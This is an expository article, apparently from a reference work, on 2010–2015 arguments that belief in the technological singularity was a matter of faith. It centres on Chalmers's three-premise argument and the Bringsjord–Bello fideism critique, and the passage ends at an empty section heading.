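# Charges that belief in the singularity and superintelligence was faith or religion, 2010–2015

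## What people believed about the singularity, and three ways of calling it religious

The singularity is a predicted time when machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange for anyone to foresee. Between 2010 and 2015, several scholars and technologists argued that people who expected it relied on faith rather than science. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), by the scholar of religion Robert Geraci, drew parallels between popular robotics books and ancient Jewish and Christian prophecy. In the 2012 essay collection *The Singularity Hypothesis*, Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello called the belief fideistic, meaning based on faith rather than reason, and Diane Proudfoot asked whether the hope of living on as software was science or faith. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier made a similar charge in his 2014 essay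 "The Myth of AI".

These critics objected to different beliefs, and for different reasons. Some of the people they criticised hoped to live forever, and others feared that machines would kill everyone.

### From Good to Kurzweil

The idea of the singularity is older than the name. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the twentieth century. He wrote that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how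 to keep it under control. Some later quotations leave out that condition.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, began using the word "singularity" in this sense in 1983. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based these dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He also thought the outcome might be bad, possibly including human extinction. He acknowledged that the singularity might never happen. If single neurons do far more computing than most people assumed, he said, the machines of 1992 might have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. In that case, hardware progress would start to level off in the early 2000s and nothing would ever "wake up". This matters for the later dispute because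 Vinge had named an observable result that would have counted against him.

Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) brought the idea to a mass readership. Kurzweil was an inventor who had built businesses on speech recognition and machine reading. He started from what he called the law of accelerating returns, which holds that progress compounds because better technology makes better tools for making technology. In a set of questions and answers about the book, he said that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every year, growing a thousandfold in ten years and a billionfold in thirty. He estimated that matching the function of the whole brain would take roughly 10^16 calculations a second, and that this much computing power would cost about $1,000 by 2020. He expected researchers to have working models of all the brain's regions by the mid-2020s and the means to recreate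 human intelligence by the end of that decade. He set the singularity for 2045.

Kurzweil also offered a way to escape death, which was not necessary to Good's argument. He expected that tiny robots in the capillaries would scan the brain, and that engineers could then run the record on much faster hardware. Copying a person's mind into software is usually called uploading. "Our mortality will be in our own hands," he wrote, but he added that living as long as one likes is different from living forever.

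By 2007 the term "singularity" had so many uses that Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted them into schools in a post on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), then called the Singularity Institute. He credited Kurzweil with the claim that technological change follows smooth and predictable curves, Vinge with the claim that nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do, and Good and himself with the self-improvement loop. He argued that the bold versions of these claims conflict. Forecasting 2099 by extending today's hardware curve past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines means predicting what Vinge thought unpredictable. It also assumes a steady pace that a runaway loop would break.

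### Chalmers's three premises

The most careful statement of the case came from a philosopher with no product or timetable to defend. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, complained that academics had mostly ignored the idea, and he set out the argument so that opponents could see which step they had to reject. He used three grades of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

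1. Before long, AI will exist.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long.

Every line of Chalmers's argument includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a deliberate ban. Chalmers did not define it as whatever might prevent a singularity, because that would make the conclusion nearly trivial. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, a much slower timeline than Kurzweil's.

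Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, that people will one day be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that such a simulation would count as AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and faster. One objection is that some non-physical process steers the brain. Chalmers thought there was little evidence for that but did not call the matter settled. He also admitted that AI had a history of optimistic forecasts followed by disappointments, and that these failures ought to change people's expectations.

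The second premise depends on how people first reach human level. If the method is "extendible", meaning that its users can easily improve it, better results should follow. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution all look extendible. Ordinary reproduction does not, and neither does brain simulation alone, since a more faithful copy of a brain is no smarter than the original. Chalmers answered that fast simulated brains would still speed up the search for an extendible method.

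Good's loop supplies the third premise, which is the one most open to challenge. If each machine can build a successor that surpasses it by at least as much as the first AI+ machine surpassed its maker, the series eventually reaches superintelligence. This requires what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He saw that it might fail. If a 10 percent gain in intelligence yields only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on, the series can continue forever without getting more than about 21 percent above its starting point, so machines would be more intelligent than people but there would be no intelligence explosion.

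Chalmers's argument includes neither Moore's law, the regular growth in the power of computer chips, nor life after death, though critics often took both to be essential to it. He held that software was the bottleneck and that hardware trends were a poor guide. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but gave it better than even odds before 2100. He discussed uploading at length, but as a separate question, and later published those pages as a chapter of their own (Chalmers 2014, *Mind Uploading*). The argument also leaves out consciousness, since for its purposes he measured intelligence wholly by behaviour.

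### Four beliefs under one name

There were, then, at least four separate things a believer in the singularity might believe.

One belief was that progress in computing would keep accelerating. Kurzweil based his case on this, and Vinge used a version of it for his dates. Yudkowsky had once used hardware trends to predict a singularity by 2021, but later dropped both the date and the reasoning. In an undated statement of its aims, the Singularity Institute gave no date for the singularity and suspected that AI was a software problem that would need new insight.

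Another belief was that people would live on as software. Kurzweil held it, as did the roboticist Hans Moravec before him, whose *Mind Children* appeared in 1988. It was never universal, even among the popular authors Geraci grouped together. Kevin Warwick, for one, expected people to keep their bodies and add computers to their brains.

Good, Vinge, Yudkowsky and Kurzweil all believed that machines would improve themselves until they surpassed humans. Chalmers defended the same claim, with the reservations just described.

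The remaining belief was that such machines may be dangerous. Vinge said so in 1993. The best-known statement of this belief was *Superintelligence*, which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published late in the period. The Oxford Martin School (2014) summarised its argument as being that the survival of many animal species now depends more on humans than on the animals themselves, and that human survival would come to depend on a superintelligence in the same way. Humans have the advantage of moving first. Kurzweil also acknowledged dangers but was much calmer about them. Asked what would protect us from a pathological AI, he said it would have to be a more intelligent AI.

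Someone could hold some of these beliefs without the others. Even if chip progress stalled, a new algorithm could still start Good's loop. A copy of a brain might turn out not to be the person it was copied from, which would end the hope of surviving as software but not affect the three premises. Someone worried about dangerous machines need not expect any personal benefit or even think the outcome was fixed. The Singularity Institute pointed out that trying to intervene would make no sense if it were. Still, critics had an excuse for treating the beliefs as one, because Kurzweil held all four in some form and he was the one on magazine covers and in films.

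### The rapture of the nerds

People joked that the singularity was religious before they argued that it was. The SF Encyclopedia credits the phrase "the Rapture for nerds" to a character in Ken MacLeod's 1998 novel *The Cassini Division*. In the theology of some Christians, the rapture is the moment at the end of time when Jesus takes the faithful up to heaven and leaves everyone else behind. Believers in the singularity made the same joke. In 1999, the technology magazine Red Herring reported that the Extropians, a group who expected to overcome the limits of the human body through surgery, nanotechnology and uploading, spoke among themselves of "the technorapture".

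Around 2005 the novelist Cory Doctorow wrote in *When the Singularity is More Than a Literary Device* that he could not tell whether the singularity was a technical belief system or a spiritual one. He thought it had the trappings of a spiritual one, with its promise that if you live rightly and last long enough, your consciousness will shed its flesh. In the same article he also raised an engineering objection. Kurzweil had proposed to find a working model of a scanned brain by artificial evolution, generating many candidates and keeping the best. This requires a test of fitness, and Doctorow could not see how a machine would judge which of a trillion models was most like a particular conscious person. Kurzweil conceded that his earlier book had used "a sleight of hand" there and said the new one did better. Doctorow's objection would have been just as strong without the word "rapture".

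The religious label reached engineers through IEEE Spectrum's *Waiting for the Rapture*, the opening editorial of a special report in June 2008. It mocked "the creed of the singularitarians" and accused them of forecasting great advances soon enough to save their own lives. That is a fair reason to suspect their dates, but the editorial's other arguments were much weaker. At one point it rejected Kurzweil's conclusion on the ground that "we all know it's wrong". Despite its tone, it accepted that some versions of the singularity do without everlasting life, and it treated a conscious machine as a matter of time. It disputed mind uploading, particularly the claim that it would happen soon.

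John Horgan, a science journalist, went further in the same issue. He called the singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision" and contrasted it with poverty, climate change and nuclear proliferation, which he considered the serious problems of the day. The Dish's *The Singularity* (2008) reprinted the passage. The next year Lanier told David Kushner, for the Rolling Stone profile *When Humans & Machines Merge*, that the singularity was a new religion and a "particularly kooky one".

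### Three charges

None of these remarks made clear what calling the singularity a religion was supposed to establish. It could be any of three things.

Critics who called belief in the singularity religious could be making one of three charges. The epistemic charge is that believers have little or no evidence. Fideism is the view that one may, or should, believe something important on little or no evidence, and a belief held in that way is fideistic. The comparative charge is that the belief has the form or ancestry of a religious one, and it relies on terms from religious history. Eschatology is teaching about the end of the world or the final fate of humanity. Apocalypticism is a particular eschatology, found in early Judaism and Christianity, which holds that a corrupt world will soon give way to a perfect one. The functional charge is that the belief does in society what religion does,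 in that it gathers people, gives their lives direction and determines where money and attention go.

Suppose the people of a valley believe that the dam above them will burst next spring. A critic objects that nobody has inspected the dam. To support her objection, she has to show that the villagers' reasons are inadequate. If she succeeds, they should lose confidence in their belief, though the dam may still burst. A historian says that their story follows Noah's, including the boat on the hillside. He needs old texts and evidence of how the story spread, and if he is right, the idea did not come purely from engineering. An anthropologist who has spent a year there reports that the villagers meet every week and give a tenth of their income to the boat. Her report refutes any villager who insists that the belief is only a technical opinion. If an engineer then finds a widening crack in the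 dam, the critic's objection fails, but the historian's and anthropologist's findings still hold.

Bringsjord and his co-authors made the epistemic charge. Geraci made the comparative and functional charges, and he said that the promises in the robotics books mattered for public debate whether or not they were plausible. Proudfoot and Lanier combined more than one kind of charge.

Kurzweil's own statements made it easy to bring the comparative charge against him. He told PBS that evolution is "a spiritual process" in which entities become "more godlike", and Geraci notes that Kurzweil wrote in his 2005 book of the need for a new religion. Chalmers's premises contain nothing like this. To extend the comparison to Chalmers, a critic has to find a likeness to religion in his argument itself, or show that the argument would have persuaded nobody without the older religious hope behind it.

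## The 2012 argument that belief in the singularity is fideistic

In their chapter of the 2012 collection *Singularity Hypotheses*, Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello criticized Chalmers's argument directly. Their criticism came from inside the field. Selmer Bringsjord is an AI researcher at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute who works with formal logic, and Bello was then at the US Office of Naval Research. They argued that nobody had given adequate grounds for expecting the singularity, and that people who expected it anyway were therefore fideists. They did not argue that it won't happen. They wrote that we all have friends who hold religious beliefs without adequate grounds, and that we don't conclude from this that those beliefs are false.

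The 2012 paper uses "the singularity" to mean only the arrival of computing machines vastly more intelligent than people, and leaves out uploading. The belief it criticizes is that such machines will arrive within a century. The authors thought this limit very generous, since none of the dated forecasts they had collected went past 2030.

### Miracles and machines

The authors first placed the singularity in a class of events that are weighty, unseen and temporally removed. An event is weighty if knowing about it would make rational people substantially change their beliefs and behaviour. It is unseen if it involves beings nobody has yet observed. It is temporally removed if it lies outside the recent past and the immediate future. Their examples of temporally removed events include the First World War, a large part of California falling into the Pacific, and the arrival in 2020 of aliens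 more intelligent than most living Norwegians.

The standard examples of the class are Christian miracles, such as the virgin birth and the Resurrection. The authors drew on the Letter to the Hebrews, which describes faith as being sure of what we hope for and certain of what we do not see. They added that the singularity is not supernatural. It resembles the Resurrection in that a great deal depends on it and nobody can observe it directly.

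The comparison favors religion over belief in the singularity. According to the chapter, plenty of Christians have defended their beliefs. William Paley argued for the miracles from premises, Gary Habermas argued for the Resurrection from historical evidence, and Richard Swinburne tried to show only that God's existence is more probable than not. *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, an abstract that the two Bringsjords wrote for the project in 2011, was blunter. It said that one should not take the belief seriously unless one welcomes it as a religious view "of the lowest order". The finished chapter leaves out that line and softens the definition of fideism. The abstract defined a fideist as someone who thinks one ought to believe with no evidence, or even because of hard evidence to the contrary, and the 2012 chapter changed this to "little or no evidence".

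### The scale and the three standards

To say how much evidence is enough, the authors borrowed a scale from the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm, who ranked propositions by how strongly a rational person may believe them. It has nine levels, from "certain" down to "certainly false". The top five matter here:

- **Certain:** truths of logic, and "I exist".
- **Evident:** what a healthy, sober person perceives, such as a coffee cup on the desk.
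- **Beyond reasonable doubt:** roughly what an American jury needs for a murder conviction.
- **Probable:** more likely than not, though too weak for a conviction.
- **Counterbalanced:** no more reason to believe than to disbelieve, so that a rational person would not bet either way.

"Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic" then defined three views about what it takes to believe in a weighty, unseen and temporally removed event. Rationalism requires a formally valid deductive argument whose premises are certain (strong rationalism), evident (moderate rationalism) or probable (weak rationalism). Empiricism requires direct sense perception of the being or event, perhaps with some deduction added. Fideism drops these requirements and says that one ought to believe anyway. The paper used "little or no evidence" to mean that every argument for the claim contains at least one proposition that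 is counterbalanced or worse.

"Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic" described its authors as strong rationalists, who believe a claim about something weighty and unseen only if it can be proved from logic and "I exist". This is a startling position, because it rules out belief in the First World War for most people now alive. They counted the Resurrection as unseen for later generations, and the war is unseen in the same way for anyone born in 1960. The war was also weighty, and nobody can prove from those premises that it happened, so a strong rationalist born that year ought not to believe in it. Their case doesn't depend on strong rationalism, however, because they let the believer in the singularity try every grade of rationalism in turn.

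The authors argue by elimination. They take what they identify as the best argument for the singularity, Good's as modernised by Chalmers, and ask whether its premises satisfy any grade of rationalism and whether perception supports it. If it fails both tests, only fideism remains as a basis for the belief.

"Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic" accepts that Chalmers's three-premise argument is valid, but its version omits his time limits and his phrase "absent defeaters," which allowed for events such as wars and bans. Without that exception, each premise claims more than Chalmers did and is easier to doubt. The paper notes that Chalmers expected superintelligence within centuries, but sets that period aside as too long to be foreseeable. It then examines his argument anyway, as the main support for a prediction about the next hundred years. Chalmers did give better than even odds of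 human-level AI before 2100, so the criticism partly applies to him, but he had not offered the three premises as proof of a date.

### Could the mind be more than a computer?

To show that the first premise is not certain, the authors described a situation in which it is false. Suppose human minds are more powerful than a Turing machine, the idealised computer that Alan Turing described in 1936, which can do anything an ordinary computer can. Suppose also that AI runs on ordinary computers, and that an ordinary computer could carry out the process by which people build AI. Then AI never reaches the human level. This situation involves no contradiction, so mathematics and logic alone cannot establish that human-level AI will come.

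Hypercomputation is information processing beyond Turing's limit. The paper's example was the infinite-time Turing machine, which the mathematicians Joel Hamkins and Andy Lewis explored in 2000. It completes infinitely many steps and then continues. No ordinary computer can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop, but an infinite-time machine could run the program forever and then check whether it had stopped. The machine is a mathematical object, and nobody knows how to build one.

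This argument does refute certainty, but a believer can accept it and keep believing, since the same method shows that tomorrow's sunrise isn't certain. In a more important step, the authors then argued that the first premise isn't beyond reasonable doubt either, because it isn't beyond reasonable doubt that people who believe in hypercomputing minds are wrong. They called this reasoning "water-tight".

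Michael Anissimov, a futurist associated with the Singularity Institute, objected in a reply printed with the chapter. He found it hard to see any basis for the claim that people exceed Turing machines. He wrote that most cognitive scientists suppose intelligence consists of many fuzzy algorithms, and that according to the Church–Turing thesis a Turing machine can carry out any algorithm. He suspected that his opponents started from an intuition that humans are special and then looked for arguments to support it.

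Part of Anissimov's complaint fails. "Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic" only supposes that minds hypercompute, and its argument only needs that possibility to remain open. The Church–Turing thesis doesn't rule it out, since the thesis is about algorithms and the question is whether the mind is one. But the complaint does have force against the claim that the doubt is "reasonable". A juror should not acquit because of a possibility that nobody has ruled out. Reasonable doubt needs some positive ground, and the only ground in the chapter is two references to earlier works that Selmer Bringsjord had co-written.

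Those works have not settled the matter. In *Will AI Succeed?*, the computer scientist William Rapaport (2022) wrote that no argument that cognition is non-computable has been generally accepted, as the proofs about the halting problem have. He was drafting one side of a debate book, and Bringsjord was to write the other. Bringsjord has not changed his mind, and his home page still listed "The Modal Argument for Hypercomputing Minds" in 2026.

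### The "logically brittle" paper

Bringsjord argued the point more forcefully in a 2012 companion paper, *Belief in the Singularity is Logically Brittle*, one of 26 commentaries on Chalmers's article. As Chalmers summarised it in his reply, the main argument is that a system at the level of a Turing machine can never create a system at the level above. If superintelligence belongs to that higher level, a series of machines that starts with ordinary AI can never reach it, and one of the three premises must be false. A secondary argument repeats the scenario from the fideism chapter, in which humans are already at the higher level and AI cannot reach it.

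Unlike the claim about faith, this one would show, if it succeeded, that the singularity cannot come about in the way Chalmers described, whatever anyone's reasons for believing in it. Chalmers took it seriously enough to list Bringsjord among the only three of seven wholehearted sceptics who had engaged with his argument in detail, and he then raised four objections to Bringsjord's claim.

The most damaging objection is that intelligence does not depend on computational level alone. As far as anyone knows, mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein all fit within the Turing level, yet they differ enormously in intelligence. Bringsjord had given no reason to think any human is near the top of that level. If intelligence greater than Einstein's is possible within it, ordinary computers could be superintelligent without hypercomputing.

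Chalmers also questioned what "create" means. The mathematics limits what a machine can produce from its own resources plus digital inputs and outputs. A machine that can observe and move physical things might assemble a device that draws extra power from nature, if nature contains any. The same ambiguity affects an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Its entry *Artificial Intelligence*, which Bringsjord wrote with Naveen Govindarajulu, says that a linear-bounded automaton, roughly a Turing machine whose memory is limited by the length of its input, cannot create a Turing machine. Such an automaton cannot do everything a Turing machine does, but it can print the full specification of a universal Turing machine, because that is a fixed string of symbols, which even a much simpler device can print. Whether anyone can then build the machine is a question of physics, since it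 depends on the materials available.

The other two objections concern the idea that people hypercompute, which Chalmers thought there was little reason to believe. Elsewhere Bringsjord had appealed to Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some statements about numbers undecided. Some philosophers infer that mathematicians are not such systems, because they can see that some of those statements are true. Chalmers thinks these arguments fail, and Bringsjord co-wrote a refutation of the best-known recent version, by the physicist Roger Penrose. Finally, Bringsjord's scenario assumes that engineers could not use the brain's natural processes to make a machine hypercompute, and Chalmers asked why they could not if human brains do.

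### A toddler and a programming class

After certainty and reasonable doubt, the authors turned to what is evident, which mostly means what people perceive. They argued that nothing we perceive gives us reason to expect human-level AI. A sharp toddler, they wrote, could out-talk any machine of 2012, and no machine could take a standard mathematical specification of an arbitrary function on the natural numbers and write a program to compute it, even for the functions that teachers set for beginners.

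Computers have since surpassed both examples, but the programming test was oddly designed even for 2012. If "arbitrary" has its usual meaning, people can't pass the test either, because some precisely specified functions can't be computed by any program. Vinge, whose reply was also printed with the chapter, thought the simple version sounded achievable with the computers and software of the day, at least at a level that could compete with people. "Tell me more!" he wrote. He added that the milestones AI had already passed were trivial only to people who called them that afterwards.

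The remaining position was weak rationalism, on which the believer claims only that each premise is probable. The authors said they had not met such humility among people proclaiming superintelligent machines, but there were examples. Some years earlier, Bostrom had claimed in *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously* only that people should assign "substantial probability" to machines outsmarting humans within 50 years. Vinge had allowed in 1993 that the singularity might never happen, and Chalmers had hedged every line of his argument. The authors had so far argued mostly against levels of confidence that their more careful opponents didn't profess.

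"Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic" used the history of AI to argue against weak rationalism. It said that AI can be dated to Aristotle's work on logic, more than two thousand years ago. By 2012, hardware moved information so fast that the brain looked like "a disoriented caterpillar" beside it, yet no machine could program as well as a mediocre novice. The paper therefore considered it highly unlikely that people would produce human-level AI, though it conceded that "this isn't much of an argument."

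The concession is fair, but it comes at the point where the paper most needs an argument. How much past failure lowers the chance of future success depends on when one starts counting. Laplace's rule of succession is a crude formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, using only the number of failed attempts. If each year counts as an attempt, then after *n* years of failure the chance of success within the next *m* years is *m* / (*n* + *m* + 1). Counting from Aristotle, about 2,300 years earlier, the chance of success in the century after 2012 is about 4 percent. Counting from the 1956 conference that launched AI as a research field, it is about 64 percent. Neither number should be trusted, since the rule ignores everything known about computers and brains. But a long record of failure supports the paper's conclusion only if one includes the centuries before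 computers existed.

### What would a smarter machine have more of?

The authors offered what they called a more principled argument. Somebody who accepts the three premises as probable claims to know that machines more intelligent than humans will probably arrive. The authors said that anyone who knows this must know what the difference in intelligence consists of. They had "scoured" the writings of believers for an account of that difference and found none. They concluded that to believe without one is to proceed in the spirit of fideism.

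The authors did not accept raw speed as an answer. They agreed with Chalmers, against Kurzweil, that how fast a computer runs is separate from what it computes. Chalmers had treated an explosion of speed and an explosion of intelligence as logically independent. Bringsjord made the same point ten years later in Mind Matters' *Transcript 218 Selmer Bringsjord* (2022), where he attributed predictions based on speed to "some kind of hardware fetish". The authors wanted the difference stated in terms of which functions the superior machine could compute that people cannot.

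They foresaw that a believer would point to achievements instead, such as better chess or higher scores on intelligence tests, and they gave two answers. The first was that we already know an algorithm for perfect chess, which is to search every possible line of play, and we would not be much impressed by aliens who could run it because they had fast enough hardware. The second was that AI research was already on its way to machines with superhuman achievements that nobody would call ultraintelligent. They expected that computers would soon be able to coordinate every vehicle on the planet in real time, and they called the core functionality of such machines "rather trivial".

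A footnote describes machines that read all the world's digital information and stop crimes before they happen, and grants that superintelligence of this kind is coherent and may even be likely. The paper sets it aside because it involves no fundamentally new functionality. This is a significant concession, because if such machines are likely, worry about them is serious whether or not they deserve the word "ultraintelligent".

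One can also know that a difference exists without knowing what it consists in. Long before anyone had heard of a gene, farmers knew that some bulls sired better calves, and they could predict that careful breeding would produce better ones still. A chess beginner can know that the club champion will beat her without being able to say what the champion sees. The paper's own function L presupposes that one can rank levels of intelligence before explaining them. Understanding the difference would help a great deal in building the machine, and not understanding it is a reason to lower one's estimate of success. But weak rationalism, as the paper defines it, requires only that the premises be probable, so demanding an account of the difference adds a new condition to that definition.

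Accounts of how machines could become superhuman did exist, and Vinge repeated one in his reply. He thought the hard thing to accept was that a mind equal to ours could run on a computer, and that the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse like a person, was a moderately good criterion for this. A machine that passed the test could then be run much faster. In 1993 Vinge had called this "weak superhumanity", because he expected real superhuman intelligence to involve a lot more. The paper's point about speed doesn't answer this account, because Vinge was describing a faster humanlike mind rather than a fast chess program. A mind as capable as a good mathematician's that does a year's thinking in an afternoon would be superhuman in the sense that concerned Good. Selmer Bringsjord could not easily object that no machine would pass the Turing test, because he had conceded in 1992 that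 machines would do so one day, though he gave no date.

A more formal account had been in print for five years. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as its ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they gave a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, meaning any computable setting in which the agent acts and receives rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect there. K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. The sum runs over all such environments, and a higher total means a more intelligent agent.

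Legg and Hutter's definition has limits. Nobody can calculate K exactly in general, so any test can only approximate a true score. The definition gives neither a person's score nor a method for building a machine that scores higher. It also does not give the authors what they asked for, since it compares how well agents do, not which functions they can compute. But they had said that they could not find "even an atom" of an account, and this definition is one. It came partly from a believer, since Chalmers counted Hutter among the four commentators who wholeheartedly thought a singularity likely.

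The insistence on functions was a mistake, for the reason Chalmers gave against the "logically brittle" paper. Given unlimited time and paper, a clerk following instructions can compute anything an ordinary computer can. If intelligence is measured by what someone could compute in principle, the clerk and Einstein may well be equal.

### The missing option

Even if all of these criticisms of the three premises had succeeded, it would not follow that believers are fideists, because the authors' three standards do not cover all the ways of believing something.

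Most forecasts rest on induction. A seismologist who expects a large earthquake in California within the next century has counted past earthquakes, measured the strain along the faults and projected forward. She hasn't deduced the earthquake from premises, as Chalmers deduced superintelligence. Empiricism in the paper's sense can't support her forecast either, because nobody can perceive an event that hasn't happened. The paper applied this standard more loosely to the past. It classed Habermas's case for the Resurrection as empiricist, although Habermas had seen nothing himself and relied on the reports of people who said they had. A future event has no witnesses, so the paper's definition ruled out an empiricist case for the singularity regardless of the evidence from computing.

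Adding the premise that the faults will probably keep behaving as they have would make the seismologist's forecast a valid deduction from probable premises, and so might fit it into weak rationalism. But anyone can do the same with any forecast, including one about AI, which leaves only the question of how well the record supports the added premise. "Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic" itself reasons this way when it argues from centuries of failure to a low chance of success.

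Vinge's main reply was that pure rationalism is not much use outside mathematics. Science, he wrote, combines reasoning with observations and experiments designed to disprove as much as possible as quickly as possible, but even this is rarely possible for questions about future technology. Planners can still work out several scenarios, decide which signs would point to each, and watch for them. Vinge cheerfully conceded that some of the people involved would be "somewhat fideistic". Without such people among its entrepreneurs, he said, the world would have fewer failures but would lose or delay many wonderful innovations. This is a weak defence of the believers' reasoning, since an entrepreneur's optimism can be both useful and unjustified. His suggestion to watch for signs is the better answer, because it allows evidence to change the belief.

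Having a bad argument is also different from thinking that one needs no argument. In 1879 the English mathematician Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. Eleven years later Percy Heawood found an error in it. The theorem was true, and other people proved it in 1976. Kempe had believed it because of a faulty proof, but he was not a fideist, since he accepted that it needed a proof.

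When the 2011 abstract appeared, a commenter in the LessWrong thread *Charlie Stross: Federov's Rapture* made the same objection. The commenter wrote that most people there who expected the singularity thought they needed evidence and had it, so "the worst they can be is wrong". Another commenter added that if the Bringsjords had reasons for thinking the singularity improbable, they should present those reasons as arguments against it. "Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic" is open to this criticism because it defines fideism as a view about what one *ought* to believe, then applies the term to people who had never expressed that view.

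Chalmers in particular treated evidence as important. Carl Shulman and Bostrom objected to his argument from evolution on the grounds that we would observe intelligence on our own planet however rare it was in the universe, so our existence is poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Chalmers accepted the force of this objection and said it was probably best to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role. He also wrote that his guesses about how long brain simulation would take "are not science" but seemed reasonable to him. A reader may find those guesses too generous, but Kierkegaard, the 2012 paper's model of a fideist, did not make concessions and qualifications like these when he wrote about Abraham.

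"Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic" defines a claim as having little or no evidence when *every* argument for it contains a premise that is counterbalanced or worse. But the chapter examines only one argument, which it calls the dominant one. In their encyclopedia entry, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu counted two main arguments for the singularity, Good's and the one from the growth of hardware. The hardware argument may well be the weaker of the two, and the chapter's remarks about speed count against it, but examining one argument isn't enough to support a claim about all of them.

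Later critics have argued against the singularity without calling belief in it a matter of faith. Thorstad (2024), for example, disputed the assumption that self-improving machines would keep growing more intelligent at an accelerating rate.

### Three steps at 0.6

The rule for combining premises also gives strange results when one assigns numbers to them. The authors relied on a "weakest-link principle", under which an argument is only as strong as its weakest part. An argument with three probable premises therefore passes as weak rationalism, while one with a single counterbalanced premise counts as wishful thinking.

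Suppose someone gives human-level AI a chance of 0.6. If it comes, she gives AI above the human level a chance of 0.6, and if that comes, she gives superintelligence 0.6 as well. Each step is more likely than not. But all three have to happen, and 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 is 0.216. Someone who gives each step 0.9 ends up at 0.729. A third person is almost sure of the two later steps and undecided about the first:

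| Chance of each step | Verdict by the weakest link | Chance of superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | probable: weak rationalism | 0.216 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | probable or better: rationalism | 0.729 |
| 0.5, 0.99, 0.99 | counterbalanced: fideism | 0.490 |

The rule puts the first and third people in the wrong order. The person in the top row would count as a rationalist if she believed in superintelligence, although her own estimates put the odds at nearly four to one against it. The person in the bottom row would count as a fideist for the same belief, although her estimates give it almost even odds.

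By using this rule, the authors also missed a better objection than any they made. If the three steps are equally likely, each needs a probability of about 0.79 for the conclusion to be even as likely as not. A believer must therefore be fairly confident of every step, and calling each one "probable" is not enough.

The rule goes wrong in the other direction when several arguments support the same conclusion. Suppose there are two independent routes to human-level AI, brain simulation and better programming, each with an even chance of success. An argument from either route alone contains a counterbalanced premise, so by the paper's definition the evidence amounts to little or nothing. Yet the chance that at least one route succeeds is 0.75. Real routes would not be fully independent, since a war or a physical obstacle could block both, so the true figure would be lower, but it could still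 be well above a half.

In January 2011, before the chapter appeared, the physicist Michael Nielsen multiplied the probabilities of slightly different steps in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* His steps were human-level machines within a century, then rapid self-improvement to far beyond the human level, then a transformation of the world. He thought a reasonable person could give each of the first two steps a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and the last between 0.2 and 0.9. In his view, a lower or higher figure would imply an understanding of brains and computers that nobody had. Multiplying the extremes gave a range from 0.2 percent to just over 70 percent. With the narrower limits he considered moderate, the range was roughly 1 to 50 percent.

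One of Nielsen's readers pointed out a weakness in this. If you split a step in two and give each half the same generous limits, the lower end of the range drops, although nothing about the world has changed. Nielsen answered that the equation stays true however many steps one inserts. That is correct, but the reader was objecting to how Nielsen chose the limits. He based them on a general sense of ignorance, which doesn't determine how many steps to use. His range is better evidence that confident dismissal needed an argument than it is of where the true figure lay.

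Someone who gives the singularity a probability of 0.2 thinks it probably won't happen. She doesn't believe in it, so the charge of fideism doesn't apply to her, but she may still have good reason to prepare for it. A shipowner who learns that his ship has one chance in five of sinking doesn't believe it will sink, but he insures it and probably hires a shipwright. Chalmers thought a much lower probability was enough to justify some preparation. If there were even a 1 percent chance of a singularity in the next century, he wrote, it would be a good idea for at least a hundred people to be thinking hard about it, which would leave thousands for the internet and millions for the environment.

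"Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic" left this matter aside in a footnote on Pascal's Wager. Pascal argued that one should believe in God even if the evidence is evenly balanced, because wrongly disbelieving would bring an infinite loss. The footnote called this fideism "forced" by decision theory, and the description fits anyone who talks himself into a belief because of what is at stake. The shipowner instead keeps his estimate at one in five and acts on it. The comparison with Pascal fits better as the probability shrinks, since large enough stakes can make almost any precaution look worthwhile at one chance in a trillion. At one in five, or even one in a hundred, the precautions are like those people take against fires and floods.

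## The religious-studies reading of AI as apocalypse

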